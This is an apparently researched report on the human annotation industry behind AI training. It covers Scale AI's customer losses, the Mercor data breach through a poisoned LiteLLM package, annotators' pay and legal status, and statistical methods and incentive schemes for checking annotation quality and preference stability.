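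Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, but said it had begun reducing that work before Meta's investment. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Its new chief executive attributed the cuts to expanding too fast.

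Competitors gained from the dispute. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, told TIME that demand had tripled overnight. Mercor's revenue grew fivefold over the same six months, but customers who left Scale can't account for all of that growth, because demand for experts was already rising. Surge AI was already large, having reportedly earned more than $1 billion in 2024 without outside investors.

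### The breach at Mercor

Several developers moved work away from one shared vendor to protect their secrets. Less than a year later, attackers broke into another vendor that served several of them.

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to different companies' AI models. The attackers had apparently stolen a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. They used the credentials to publish two altered versions of the library on PyPI, the public store where programmers download Python code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates their release to 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. PyPI blocked both versions about 40 minutes later.

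The altered code searched a computer for passwords, cloud access keys and similar credentials, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. One of the two versions ran whenever Python started, even if the program being run did not use LiteLLM. Systems set to install a specific older version were not affected.

Forty minutes was long enough. In Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the company told its contractors that the malware had given an intruder access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. Stolen credentials typically keep working until somebody replaces them, which probably explains how so brief an exposure led to days of access. (The Next Web and the first lawsuit date the poisoned release to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own date fits Mercor's timeline better.)

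Nobody outside the investigation has established exactly what the intruder took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have about four terabytes of data. The Next Web lists the alleged haul as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may have included the names and social security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the gang published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims.

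Mercor finished its investigation in June and concluded that the intruder had reached the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its experts. That description is compatible with the lawsuits' figure of forty thousand people, which would be under 1% of nearly five million experts. Mercor found no evidence of fraud and offered those affected two years of credit monitoring. It also described the effect on customers as very limited, because so many of them used their own platforms.

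Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as Wired first reported. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic made no public comment. The developers worried that the intruder might have learned how they select training data, what they tell annotators to reward and which abilities they are working on. Nolan described reports of such a leak as unconfirmed. In June Mercor announced that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. It did not name the labs, so the announcement doesn't show whether Meta had returned.

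Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April, mainly alleging that it had failed to protect information it required from applicants. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions that month in the federal court for northern California, all from independent contractors who had used Mercor to find work training AI. By 23 April the Wall Street Journal had counted at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

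Some of the claims go beyond the theft. A press report collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* mentions recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. One suit also alleged that Mercor had unlawfully shared background checks and other vetting data with its partners. These remain allegations. ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients among the contractors, writes that Mercor's worker agreement sends disputes to private arbitration. If courts enforce that clause, each contractor may have to bring a separate claim.

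### Why a shared vendor is a shared point of failure

A developer can lose information through a vendor even if its own computers are secure. To judge responses the way the developer wants, annotators need to see its guidelines, examples of its model's mistakes and the responses it wants compared. A vendor with several customers may hold these materials for all of them, along with the annotators' identity documents. One stolen password could expose all of this, and each additional customer makes the vendor a more attractive target.

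Clients' information can leak without a sophisticated attack. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left project documents about its work for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from its systems. A change of ownership creates a similar risk even without a security lapse, as Google evidently concluded when Meta bought a stake in Scale.

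Separating customers' data would limit the damage, as would keeping the work on the developer's own platform, which Mercor says many of its customers do. Neither measure protects the contractors, because the company that recruited them keeps their interviews and identity documents. Using several vendors makes a developer less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives more companies access to the guidelines.

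A shared vendor could also introduce the same fault into several developers' data. If it taught all its annotators to favour long or cautious answers, every customer's data might reflect some of that preference. Differences in training may partly explain why the ratings from NVIDIA's two vendors differed. The risk of shared faults is an inference from how the business works, and outsiders would find it hard to test because developers rarely publish which vendor supplied which judgements.

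### Pay and working conditions

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) provides the most detailed recent figures for the United States. The study was by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, and TechEquity, a non-profit that campaigns on the technology industry's economic effects. They surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 at length. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Among respondents, 86% worried about paying their bills and a quarter relied on public assistance.

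Unpaid waiting lowers these earnings further. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn about $11.75 an hour at the desk. The sample is small, and the organisations behind the survey campaign for these workers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. The survey does show that low pay persisted in the United States while Mercor was advertising rates several times higher.

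Professionals face some of the same problems. In "You Could Be Next", published by The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026, Josh Dzieza reports unpaid training, time limits, unclear scoring, monitoring software and sudden cancellations of projects. Unpaid training and cancellations can make an advertised rate misleading. Someone who spends four unpaid hours qualifying for a project at $50 an hour, and then gets six hours of work before it ends, earns $30 an hour overall. Time limits and fatigue may also affect annotators' judgements.

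Workers on Mechanical Turk made similar complaints earlier. A 2016 Pew study, which Pawloski cites, found that more than half of them made less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Buyers could reject finished work and keep their money, with little risk to themselves. Kauffman describes faulty automatic suspensions, mass rejections, and bans on people who shared an internet address, including members of the same household.

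Workers responded by sharing what they knew on Turkopticon, a site for rating buyers that two student researchers, Lily Irani and Six Silberman, created in 2008. It became a worker-led organisation with more than half a million reviews, and in recent years it helped over 1,000 workers reverse mistaken suspensions. Pawloski and Kauffman both became organisers there, so they know the platform's failures unusually well, but they are also committed critics of it.

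Amazon and its supporters argued that Mechanical Turk was never meant to be a full-time job and that workers chose to accept the pay. Kauffman answers that illness left "no meaningful choice" at a time when few employers offered remote work. In the same essay, Kauffman acknowledges that people valued the platform because it let single parents, carers and people with disabilities work from home, at hours they chose, when ordinary employers would not accommodate them.

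This flexibility is a benefit, and some workers would probably accept a lower wage for it. It is a weaker justification for unpaid waiting, because a worker who has to stay at the screen in case a task appears does not control that time.

### Employment law

Most of these disputes are about whether an annotator is an employee or an independent contractor. In the United States, federal law guarantees a minimum wage and overtime pay to employees but not to contractors. Courts decide a worker's status based on "economic reality" rather than the contract's wording, asking whether the worker depends on the company or is in business for themselves. They consider factors such as who controls the work, whether the worker can make a profit or loss, and how permanent the relationship is.

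The Labor Department issued a rule in 2024 that set out six such factors and gave none automatic priority. In May 2025, while reconsidering the rule, the department told its investigators to stop applying it. The same month, it closed an investigation into Scale AI's compliance with federal wage law. Kauffman points out that the United States still has no comprehensive federal framework for data workers.

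States can go further. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it does not control the work, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade of the same kind. A company that sells annotation would seem to have particular trouble proving the second. Workers there sued Scale AI in late 2024 and Surge AI in 2025, alleging that the companies had wrongly treated them as contractors.

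The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which was designed for this kind of work, took effect in December 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the worker is presumed to be an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides how to apply the presumption, so the protection may vary considerably.

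Other parts of the directive also cover people who really are self-employed. Platforms must tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can demand written reasons for that decision or for a refusal to pay. These rules address several of the complaints about Mechanical Turk almost directly.

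The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, if the platform organises the work and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. It would probably cover an annotation marketplace that allocates tasks and scores its workers automatically, but might not cover a small vendor whose managers assign everything by hand. Ordinary employment law could still apply to that vendor's staff.

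The directive covers people who work in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An annotator in Warsaw can therefore rely on it when working for an American platform, but one in Nairobi or Manila can't, even if the platform is European and the data trains a model for European users.

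## How do platforms check the quality of annotations?

A platform records which response an annotator chose, but not whether the annotator read both, so it has to use indirect checks to find careless or confused annotators. These checks start with a test before the paid work begins and lead to some annotators being removed from the project.

Vendors publish little about their own checks, so most of the detailed evidence comes from researchers who collected data themselves. But *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of studies in which people evaluated long AI-written texts, found that only 22% of papers included any procedure to ensure annotation quality, and only 6% filtered out poor data.

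### Entry tests

Entry tests are meant to screen out people who have misunderstood the guidelines or don't intend to follow them. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, annotators took a ten-item test in their subject and generally needed a score of eight to pass. Of the 33 people recruited through Prolific, 24 passed. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) used a similar ten-item test to select annotators to compare chatbot responses.

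Short tests give many wrong results. Suppose a test has ten questions, each showing two responses, one of which is clearly better, and the pass mark is eight. Someone who guesses throughout has a 5.5% chance of passing, because 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers contain at least eight right answers. A careful annotator who gets each question right 85% of the time has an 18% chance of failing.

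Raising the pass mark to nine cuts the guesser's chance of passing to 1.1%, but the careful annotator fails 46% of the time. A longer test works better. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 15, the guesser passes 2.1% of the time and the careful annotator fails 6.7%. However, the longer test takes applicants twice as long, and they may not be paid for it.

An entry test can't show how someone will work once the test is over. Buyers on Mechanical Turk also looked at workers' records on earlier jobs, but these could be misleading. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), eight workers labelled the stance of each Reddit submission. The researchers accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more, yet several of the most prolific labelled submissions without reading them. According to the paper, buyers hesitated to reject bad work because workers might retaliate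 on review sites, so careless workers kept their high ratings.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with an answer fixed in advance, mixed into the ordinary work. It can catch an annotator who has stopped paying attention or has drifted away from the guidelines. *DARC* (2026), a study of methods for handling disagreement among annotators, used attention checks to test whether annotators were reading carefully and separate gold items to test whether they applied the scoring criteria as intended. Together, these checks made up about 10% of the items.

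The proportion of gold questions varies widely. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which collected sentiment labels for comments on Bangladesh's July uprising, used them for 2% of the work. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), they made up at least a fifth of each annotator's judgements. A high rate is expensive because the buyer pays for judgements that add nothing to the dataset. But at 2%, an annotator who judges 500 items sees only about ten gold questions, which is as weak a basis for a decision as the short entry test.

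*DARC* gives more than two failed attention checks as an example of grounds for exclusion. A fixed limit like this penalizes people who do a lot of work. An annotator who fails 1% of attention checks has an 8% chance of exceeding the limit after 100 checks and a 32% chance after 200. A limit on the percentage of failures avoids this problem. The 2019 study used one, and also alerted annotators whenever they failed a test question. Annotators learned from the alerts what the task required, but the alerts must also have revealed which questions were tests.

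Gold questions are difficult to write for preferences. If a user is panicking about a presentation and one reply is warm while the other is blunt, a platform could not fairly fail an annotator for choosing the blunt one. It could pair the warm reply with one about a different subject, but that would test only whether the annotator was paying attention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a practitioner's account of a 2023 tutorial, calls gold tasks the most efficient form of quality control in crowdsourcing but acknowledges this difficulty. It suggests using responses from a weaker model as the obviously worse option. Any less obvious gold answer also reflects someone's standard of a good response.

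### Repeated items and timing

A platform can check an annotator's consistency without deciding on a right answer by showing them the same comparison twice, some time apart. An annotator who guesses between the two responses will match their earlier choice only about half the time. Researchers seldom use this check. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported measuring whether annotators agreed with themselves.

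Showing annotators the same pair of responses twice doesn't catch those who consistently follow a bad rule. An annotator who always picks the longer response will pass every time, as will one who always picks the response on the left, unless the platform swaps the two responses on the second showing. There is no agreed interval between showings, and an annotator who sees the pair again too soon may remember the first choice. A changed answer doesn't prove carelessness, because the annotator may have had no settled preference.

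Timing checks look for people who answer too quickly to have read the material. *SLVMEval* (2026) had workers compare pairs of long videos and flagged those who were consistently among the fastest 10%. Some workers will always be the fastest, even if everyone is careful, so the researchers also looked for persistent disagreement on easy cases and very low accuracy. They manually reviewed workers who showed several of these signs and eventually excluded 227.

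The time an annotator spends is an imperfect sign of quality. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), researchers read every annotation and written explanation from Mechanical Turk workers, and rejected 49.2% of the annotations. Approved annotations took 3 minutes on average and all annotations took 2 minutes 20 seconds, which implies about 1 minute 40 seconds for rejected ones. The difference is substantial, but these are averages. A fast annotator may know the subject well, and a slow one may have left the screen open while doing something else.

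Some projects ask annotators to explain their choices in writing, which gives reviewers more to check. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had annotators on Prolific explain every preference about how AI agents handled private information. A language model flagged explanations that were too vague, and people reviewed the annotators who had many flags. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large dataset of preferences from several countries, required reasons for 28% of annotations in its main phase. Requiring reasons makes it slower to fake careful work, though annotators can get around this by using a chatbot to write them.

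### Agreement between annotators

Platforms also give the same item to several people and compare their answers. This can identify a person whose answers differ from everyone else's, or an instruction that people interpret differently. It can't catch a mistake that all the annotators share.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the proportion of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who aren't paying attention will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

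κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their usual mix of labels but applied them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of items. If each chooses A half the time, they would both choose A by chance on 25% of items and both choose B on another 25%. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is then 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.60. If each chooses A 80% of the time, Pe is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, and kappa drops to (0.8 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375, even though the annotators still agree on 80% of items.

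Correcting for chance agreement is most useful when one label is rare. If two annotators each mark 5 of 100 responses as harmful but choose none of the same ones, they agree on 90% of the responses. Their kappa is slightly below zero, which fairly reflects their failure to agree on which responses are harmful. But kappa can also be low when two careful annotators differ over a few borderline cases in a set that is nearly all harmless. James (2026) calls this the kappa paradox in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, reported both raw agreement and a chance-corrected figure because its labels were very unevenly distributed.

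Preference comparisons usually avoid this problem. If the platform shows the two responses in random order, each position should win about half the time, so Pe is close to 0.5 and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45.

Cohen's kappa applies to two annotators who have labelled the same items. On a large platform, each item may go to a different handful of people. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of annotators and missing judgements:

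α = 1 − Do/De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 0.7 means annotators disagreed 30% as much as they would have by chance. Alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are. With squared distances, ratings of 5 and 4 count as a disagreement of 1, while ratings of 5 and 1 count as 16. Weighted kappa does something similar for two annotators.

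No fixed agreement score separates good data from bad. James notes that researchers often describe ranges of kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", but that these thresholds are conventions and not everyone accepts them. The Bangladesh study required a kappa of at least 0.65 in its qualification round, and all 14 annotators met it. The same threshold would require about 83% raw agreement for InstructGPT, on a task where thoughtful people may want different things. James also recommends reporting confidence intervals, since a kappa from a small sample can be far from the true value.

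Filtering can also raise agreement figures, as it did for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference. For NVIDIA's earlier *HelpSteer2* dataset (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers kept only the three closest of up to five ratings and removed the work of annotators who seemed untrustworthy or often disagreed with others. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining ratings still differed too much.

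Some of that rise may be real improvement, but keeping the three closest ratings would raise agreement even among people who were guessing. If five people flip coins to choose between two responses, at least three will always pick the same one, and a researcher who kept only those three would report perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, but it still raises agreement, so 0.706 describes the filtered data and not how reliably the original annotators judged.

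### Estimating who is reliable

When several people have judged the same item, a majority vote can settle the label, giving everyone equal weight. Dawid-Skene aggregation, a method from 1979, instead estimates each annotator's reliability and the correct labels at the same time.

Suppose two annotators who are each right 60% of the time choose A, and a third who is right 90% of the time chooses B. Before the votes, A and B are equally likely to be correct. If A is correct, the first two are right and the third is wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If B is correct, the first two are wrong and the third is right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. B is therefore four times as likely as A, so it has an 80% chance of being correct even though the majority chose A.

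The platform doesn't know these accuracies in advance, so the method can start by provisionally treating the majority labels as correct and calculating how often each annotator matches them. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and uses the new labels to update each annotator's accuracy. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. Gold answers can provide a more reliable starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels this way when combining the judgements of two language models.

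The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of how often they give each label for each true answer. This is more useful than a single accuracy figure when an annotator marks almost everything as harmful, because their "harmful" labels are weak evidence while a "safe" label from them is strong evidence.

In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid-Skene recovered the correct label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote, whether each item had three, five or seven votes. The advantage shrank to about three points when no annotators were adversarial, and grew to around ten when annotators missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes, so these figures probably favour the method.

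Real annotators often make the same mistakes. If four out of five annotators reliably pick the longer response, a calculation that starts from majority votes will rate those four as accurate and the fifth, who checks the facts, as unreliable. The method also doesn't account for some items being harder than others. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), an alternative called GLAD estimates difficulty but gives each annotator a single ability score, so it can't represent someone who errs mainly in one direction.

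Quality ratings pose another problem for Dawid-Skene, which assigns each item to one of a fixed set of classes. *AGORA* (2026), which studies how to combine ratings from AI judges, proves that if quality varies continuously, assuming fixed classes causes an error that collecting more items doesn't remove. The same mathematics would apply to human ratings of continuously varying quality.

Like the Bradley-Terry formula, Dawid-Skene tends to treat a consistent minority preference as error, so it is questionable for combining judgements about a reply's tone, though it works well for judgements about whether the reply contains a factual error.

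### Expert review and removal

Platforms often ask senior annotators to settle disagreements. In the Bangladesh study, two annotators labelled each comment, and a senior validator decided when they differed. Difficult cases went to a small panel. The researchers kept the original labels and the annotators' confidence scores so they could later examine the disagreements.

Reviewing only disagreements saves time but misses items that both annotators got wrong. If two annotators independently answer two-way questions with 85% accuracy, they will disagree on about a quarter of items, and 3% of the labels that the platform accepts without review will be wrong. The error rate will be higher if both annotators have misread the guidelines in the same way, and no expert will see those items unless the platform also sends a sample of the agreements for review.

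Experts can also disagree, so *Play Favorites* collected three expert ratings and accepted any annotator's rating between the lowest and the highest. This avoids penalising an annotator who agrees with at least one expert, although a wide range can let careless ratings through.

An annotator who fails enough checks may lose access to the project. *PrivacyAlign* discarded everything a removed annotator had submitted. This makes sense if the person was careless throughout, but it wastes good judgements if they did well at first and then grew tired. The Bangladesh study instead paused annotators who fell below the required standard, retrained them on the cases they found difficult, and made them qualify again. It also reviewed the affected batches.

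*Brexit Means Brexit* removed workers who matched the majority of the other seven workers less than 25% of the time. It later restricted the work to people who had completed at least 20 annotations and matched the majority on at least half of them. Most submissions took no side on Brexit, so someone who chose "neither" every time without reading would probably have met this standard.

Removing annotators can also change what people's views appear to be. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

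### Paying for effort that nobody can observe

Most of these checks are meant to detect poor work after it is done. Two papers from 2025, which share several authors, study how a company could pay annotators so that they choose to work carefully. Both use a principal-agent model, the standard way in economics to describe an employer who can't directly observe a worker's effort. The company wants careful judgements, but careful work takes the annotator time and energy. The company can't check each judgement against a true label, because preferences don't have one, and a trained model's performance reflects the combined work of thousands of people, so the company has to base pay on a noisy signal.

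Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator considers each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise chooses at random. The company estimates η either by comparing the annotator's choices with an expert's or by checking whether the annotator answers repeated items the same way.

Under the expert check, an annotator matches the expert with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how strongly the two tend to favour the same responses. Suppose that in every comparison 70% of careful people prefer the warm reply, and that the expert is a typical careful person. Then c is 0.16, so a fully careful annotator will match the expert 58% of the time, and someone who only guesses will match 50%. This difference is so small that the company would need to check a very large number of items to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful 80%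 of the time.

When an annotator answers the same item twice, the probability that the answers match is (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where η is the fraction of the time the annotator is careful and δ allows for careful annotators changing their minds. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator gives the same answer 95% of the time, and a guesser does so 50% of the time. In this example, telling a fully careful annotator from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way, would take about 100 repeated items or about 10,000 expert checks.

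Real datasets contain a mixture of clear and close comparisons, so expert checks do better than that. Liu and colleagues calculated the best performance any expert check could achieve on four preference datasets. On three of them, such a check would need to cover about 100 to 500 items per annotator to reduce the error to a reasonable level. On the fourth, where one response was usually clearly better, it would need far fewer. If an annotator judges 1,000 items a week, the company might have to re-examine several hundred of them, and it could instead hire the experts to do the annotation.

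The paper then compares two contracts. The first pays a basic wage plus a fixed bonus if the annotator passes the check. The second pays in proportion to the share of checked items that match. Liu and colleagues measure how much worse off the company is under each contract than if it could observe effort directly. When the number of checked items, n, is large, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. At those rates, going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its earlier size under the bonus and 25% under proportional pay.

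These results depend on annotators disliking risk. Someone who works carefully can still miss a bonus through bad luck, so the company has to pay more to make up for that risk. Proportional pay reduces the risk by spreading it over many items. If annotators cared only about their average earnings, proportional pay would remove the loss entirely, however few items the company checked.

The calculations support using repeated items when comparisons are close, but Liu and colleagues did not test the contracts on people. Their model also defines careless work as random choice, whereas an annotator paid for consistency could earn the full amount by always picking the longer response without reading either. Platforms would need to combine repeated items with a check that penalises such shortcuts.

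The companion paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), bases the payment on gold questions instead. The company estimates the annotator's effort as the level that would make their gold answers most likely, and pays a bonus if that estimate is high enough. The paper covers a wider range of tasks than the first, including writing answers, and finds the same slow rate of improvement for the bonus.

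The reason is that annotators adapt. If a company keeps the pass mark fixed and adds more gold questions, a careful annotator soon becomes almost certain to pass. They can then relax a little and still expect the bonus, so their effort falls towards the pass mark. An ordinary statistical test doesn't have this problem, because what it measures doesn't respond to the test. According to the paper, the bonus still gives the company clearer control over minimum effort than proportional pay does.

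Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions need answers that are known with certainty and should look like the rest of the work, because annotators who can spot them can save their effort for those questions. They propose having a reward model select the comparisons it is most confident about and having people check the selection. On most of six preference datasets, one such model matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about.

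In one experiment, 90 people on Prolific each made nine comparisons, judging which of two responses was safer. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the basic payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions: passed both gold | Accuracy on other questions: failed at least one | Difference |
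|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden gold questions separated better annotators from worse ones more sharply, as the theory predicts. But each person answered only seven other questions, and with 90 people, a four-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. The paper recommends tens of gold questions; with only two, an annotator who guessed would earn the bonus a quarter of the time. Both groups were offered the same bonus, so the trial doesn't show that the bonus made anyone work harder.

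Another drawback of choosing gold questions by a reward model's confidence is that it may reward annotators for agreeing with the model. This method tests them on cases that are easy for the model and would leave close comparisons, where careful reading matters most, largely unchecked.

### When disagreement is not an error

Requiring annotators to agree can mean discarding a lot of data. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote several criteria for each prompt, such as whether a video description follows events in order. Three PhD students then judged which response better met each criterion, or declared a tie.

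Jin and colleagues removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not reach a consensus. Since 3,725 comparisons remained, they must have started with about 6,000 and lost roughly 900 to disagreement, almost one in five of the samples with usable criteria.

The reported Krippendorff's alpha is 0.701. If the three possible answers were equally common, any two annotators would have disagreed on about 20% of items on average. This agreement is respectable, but it comes from three people with similar training who had an explicit criterion for every judgement. A more varied group judging general helpfulness would probably disagree more. Because the filtering removed cases where people were divided, the test also can't measure whether a reward model is overconfident on them.

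Whether it was worth losing those 900 comparisons depends on why the annotators disagreed. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams, and identified five sources of problems. The examples below illustrate them with the user who is panicking about a presentation.

| Source | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator confuses the two replies | Give feedback or retrain the annotator |
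| Ambiguity | The guidelines don't rank warmth against brevity | Rewrite the guidelines and collect new judgements |
| Impossibility | The screen cuts off the end of one reply | Repair or remove the item |
| Subjectivity | Two attentive annotators like different tones | Settle the matter in the guidelines, or keep both judgements |
| Identity | A language model answers when the project wants people's preferences | Remove that annotator's work |

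Annotator error, different readings of the guidelines, different values, difficult items and broken items can all produce the same low agreement score, so the platform needs other evidence to tell them apart. If an annotator often gives different answers to the same comparison, error is a likely explanation. If two annotators each stand by their own choice, they probably either read the guidelines differently or have different values, and their written reasons may show which. The platform can also clarify the guidelines and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, the wording probably caused it, although strict guidelines can also make people suppress a real difference of view. Letting annotators mark an item as impossible to judge separates broken items from difficult ones.

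Platforms don't always look for the cause of low agreement between annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which annotation managers often treated low agreement as annotator error and rejected many people's work without paying for it. When the guidelines are at fault, people go unpaid for following them as best they could, and their replacements will face the same unclear instructions.

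## Do annotators' choices reflect stable preferences?

An annotator can read two responses carefully, follow the guidelines, and still have no settled view of which is better. The platform requires a choice anyway, and stores it in the same form as a choice made with conviction. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have worked hard on combining annotators' judgements, but have rarely asked whether those judgements express preferences at all.

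Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers close to random. People without an opinion often supply one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people also build preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons of AI responses are too clear-cut for this to matter. They worry mainly about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

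### Four kinds of response

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference to report. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, one annotator scored the same exchange three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user said hello, and the model returned the greeting and offered to help. It is hard to think of a preference about routine greetings that would produce all three scores.

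A constructed preference is one the annotator forms while answering. Another PRISM annotator gave scores of 87 and 54, on separate occasions, to a model's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which quality the annotator noticed first.

Measurement artefacts come from the task or from how the annotator carried it out. In one case, the model repeated the user's question word for word. The annotator gave this obvious failure a 1 on one occasion and a 47 on another, probably without reading it properly the second time.

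Genuine preferences persist when circumstances change. If an annotator picks the warmer of two replies to a user panicking about a presentation, and picks it again a week later with the replies' positions swapped, that annotator probably prefers warmth. Some genuine preferences are still unsettled, and Ghafouri and colleagues put one PRISM case in this group, in which a response agreeing with a user's political statement received scores of 63 and 85.

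They recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people are constructing preferences, repairing tasks that produce artefacts, and training on the rest. But a single click looks the same in all four cases, so a developer needs more than one answer from each person to tell the cases apart.

### Consistency tests

| Test | Data it needs | What a failure suggests |
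|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item, shown to the same annotator in separate sessions | No real preference |
| Wording | Two versions of an item that ask the same thing in different words | A preference built from the wording |
| Order | The same two responses in both positions | A shortcut, such as taking the first acceptable response |
| Related items | Several items about one value, with an identifier for each annotator | No coherent position, or an unsettled one |
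| Groups | Several items about one concept, with data on who answered | People understand the criterion differently |

For the first three tests, an annotator's score is the share of repeated items that get the same answer. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count two answers as the same if they are within 15 points.

Asking an annotator the same question twice doesn't show whether annotators understand a criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They would choose different replies for the panicking user, but each would choose consistently. Harvey and colleagues describe this as the difference between reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity, which is whether it is correct. A model's scores can also be reliable without being valid. In *From Citations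 to Contributions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced its own scores for sections of research articles more closely than people reproduced theirs, but a model can repeat the same bias every time.

Researchers seldom run such tests, but Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic version would be cheap. If five annotators each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and gives each annotator 100 repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which seems too few. With 20 repeats of a two-way choice, someone who only guesses has a one-in-four chance of matching at least 12 of their earlier answers, while someone whose true match rate is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95%.

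### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, were not designed for these tests, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched both for pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had judged. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

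Both counts include differences that even an attentive annotator might well show. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in about half the annotator was scoring two different answers. The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to be based on a much broader count of about 44,000 pairs, which probably has the same problem.

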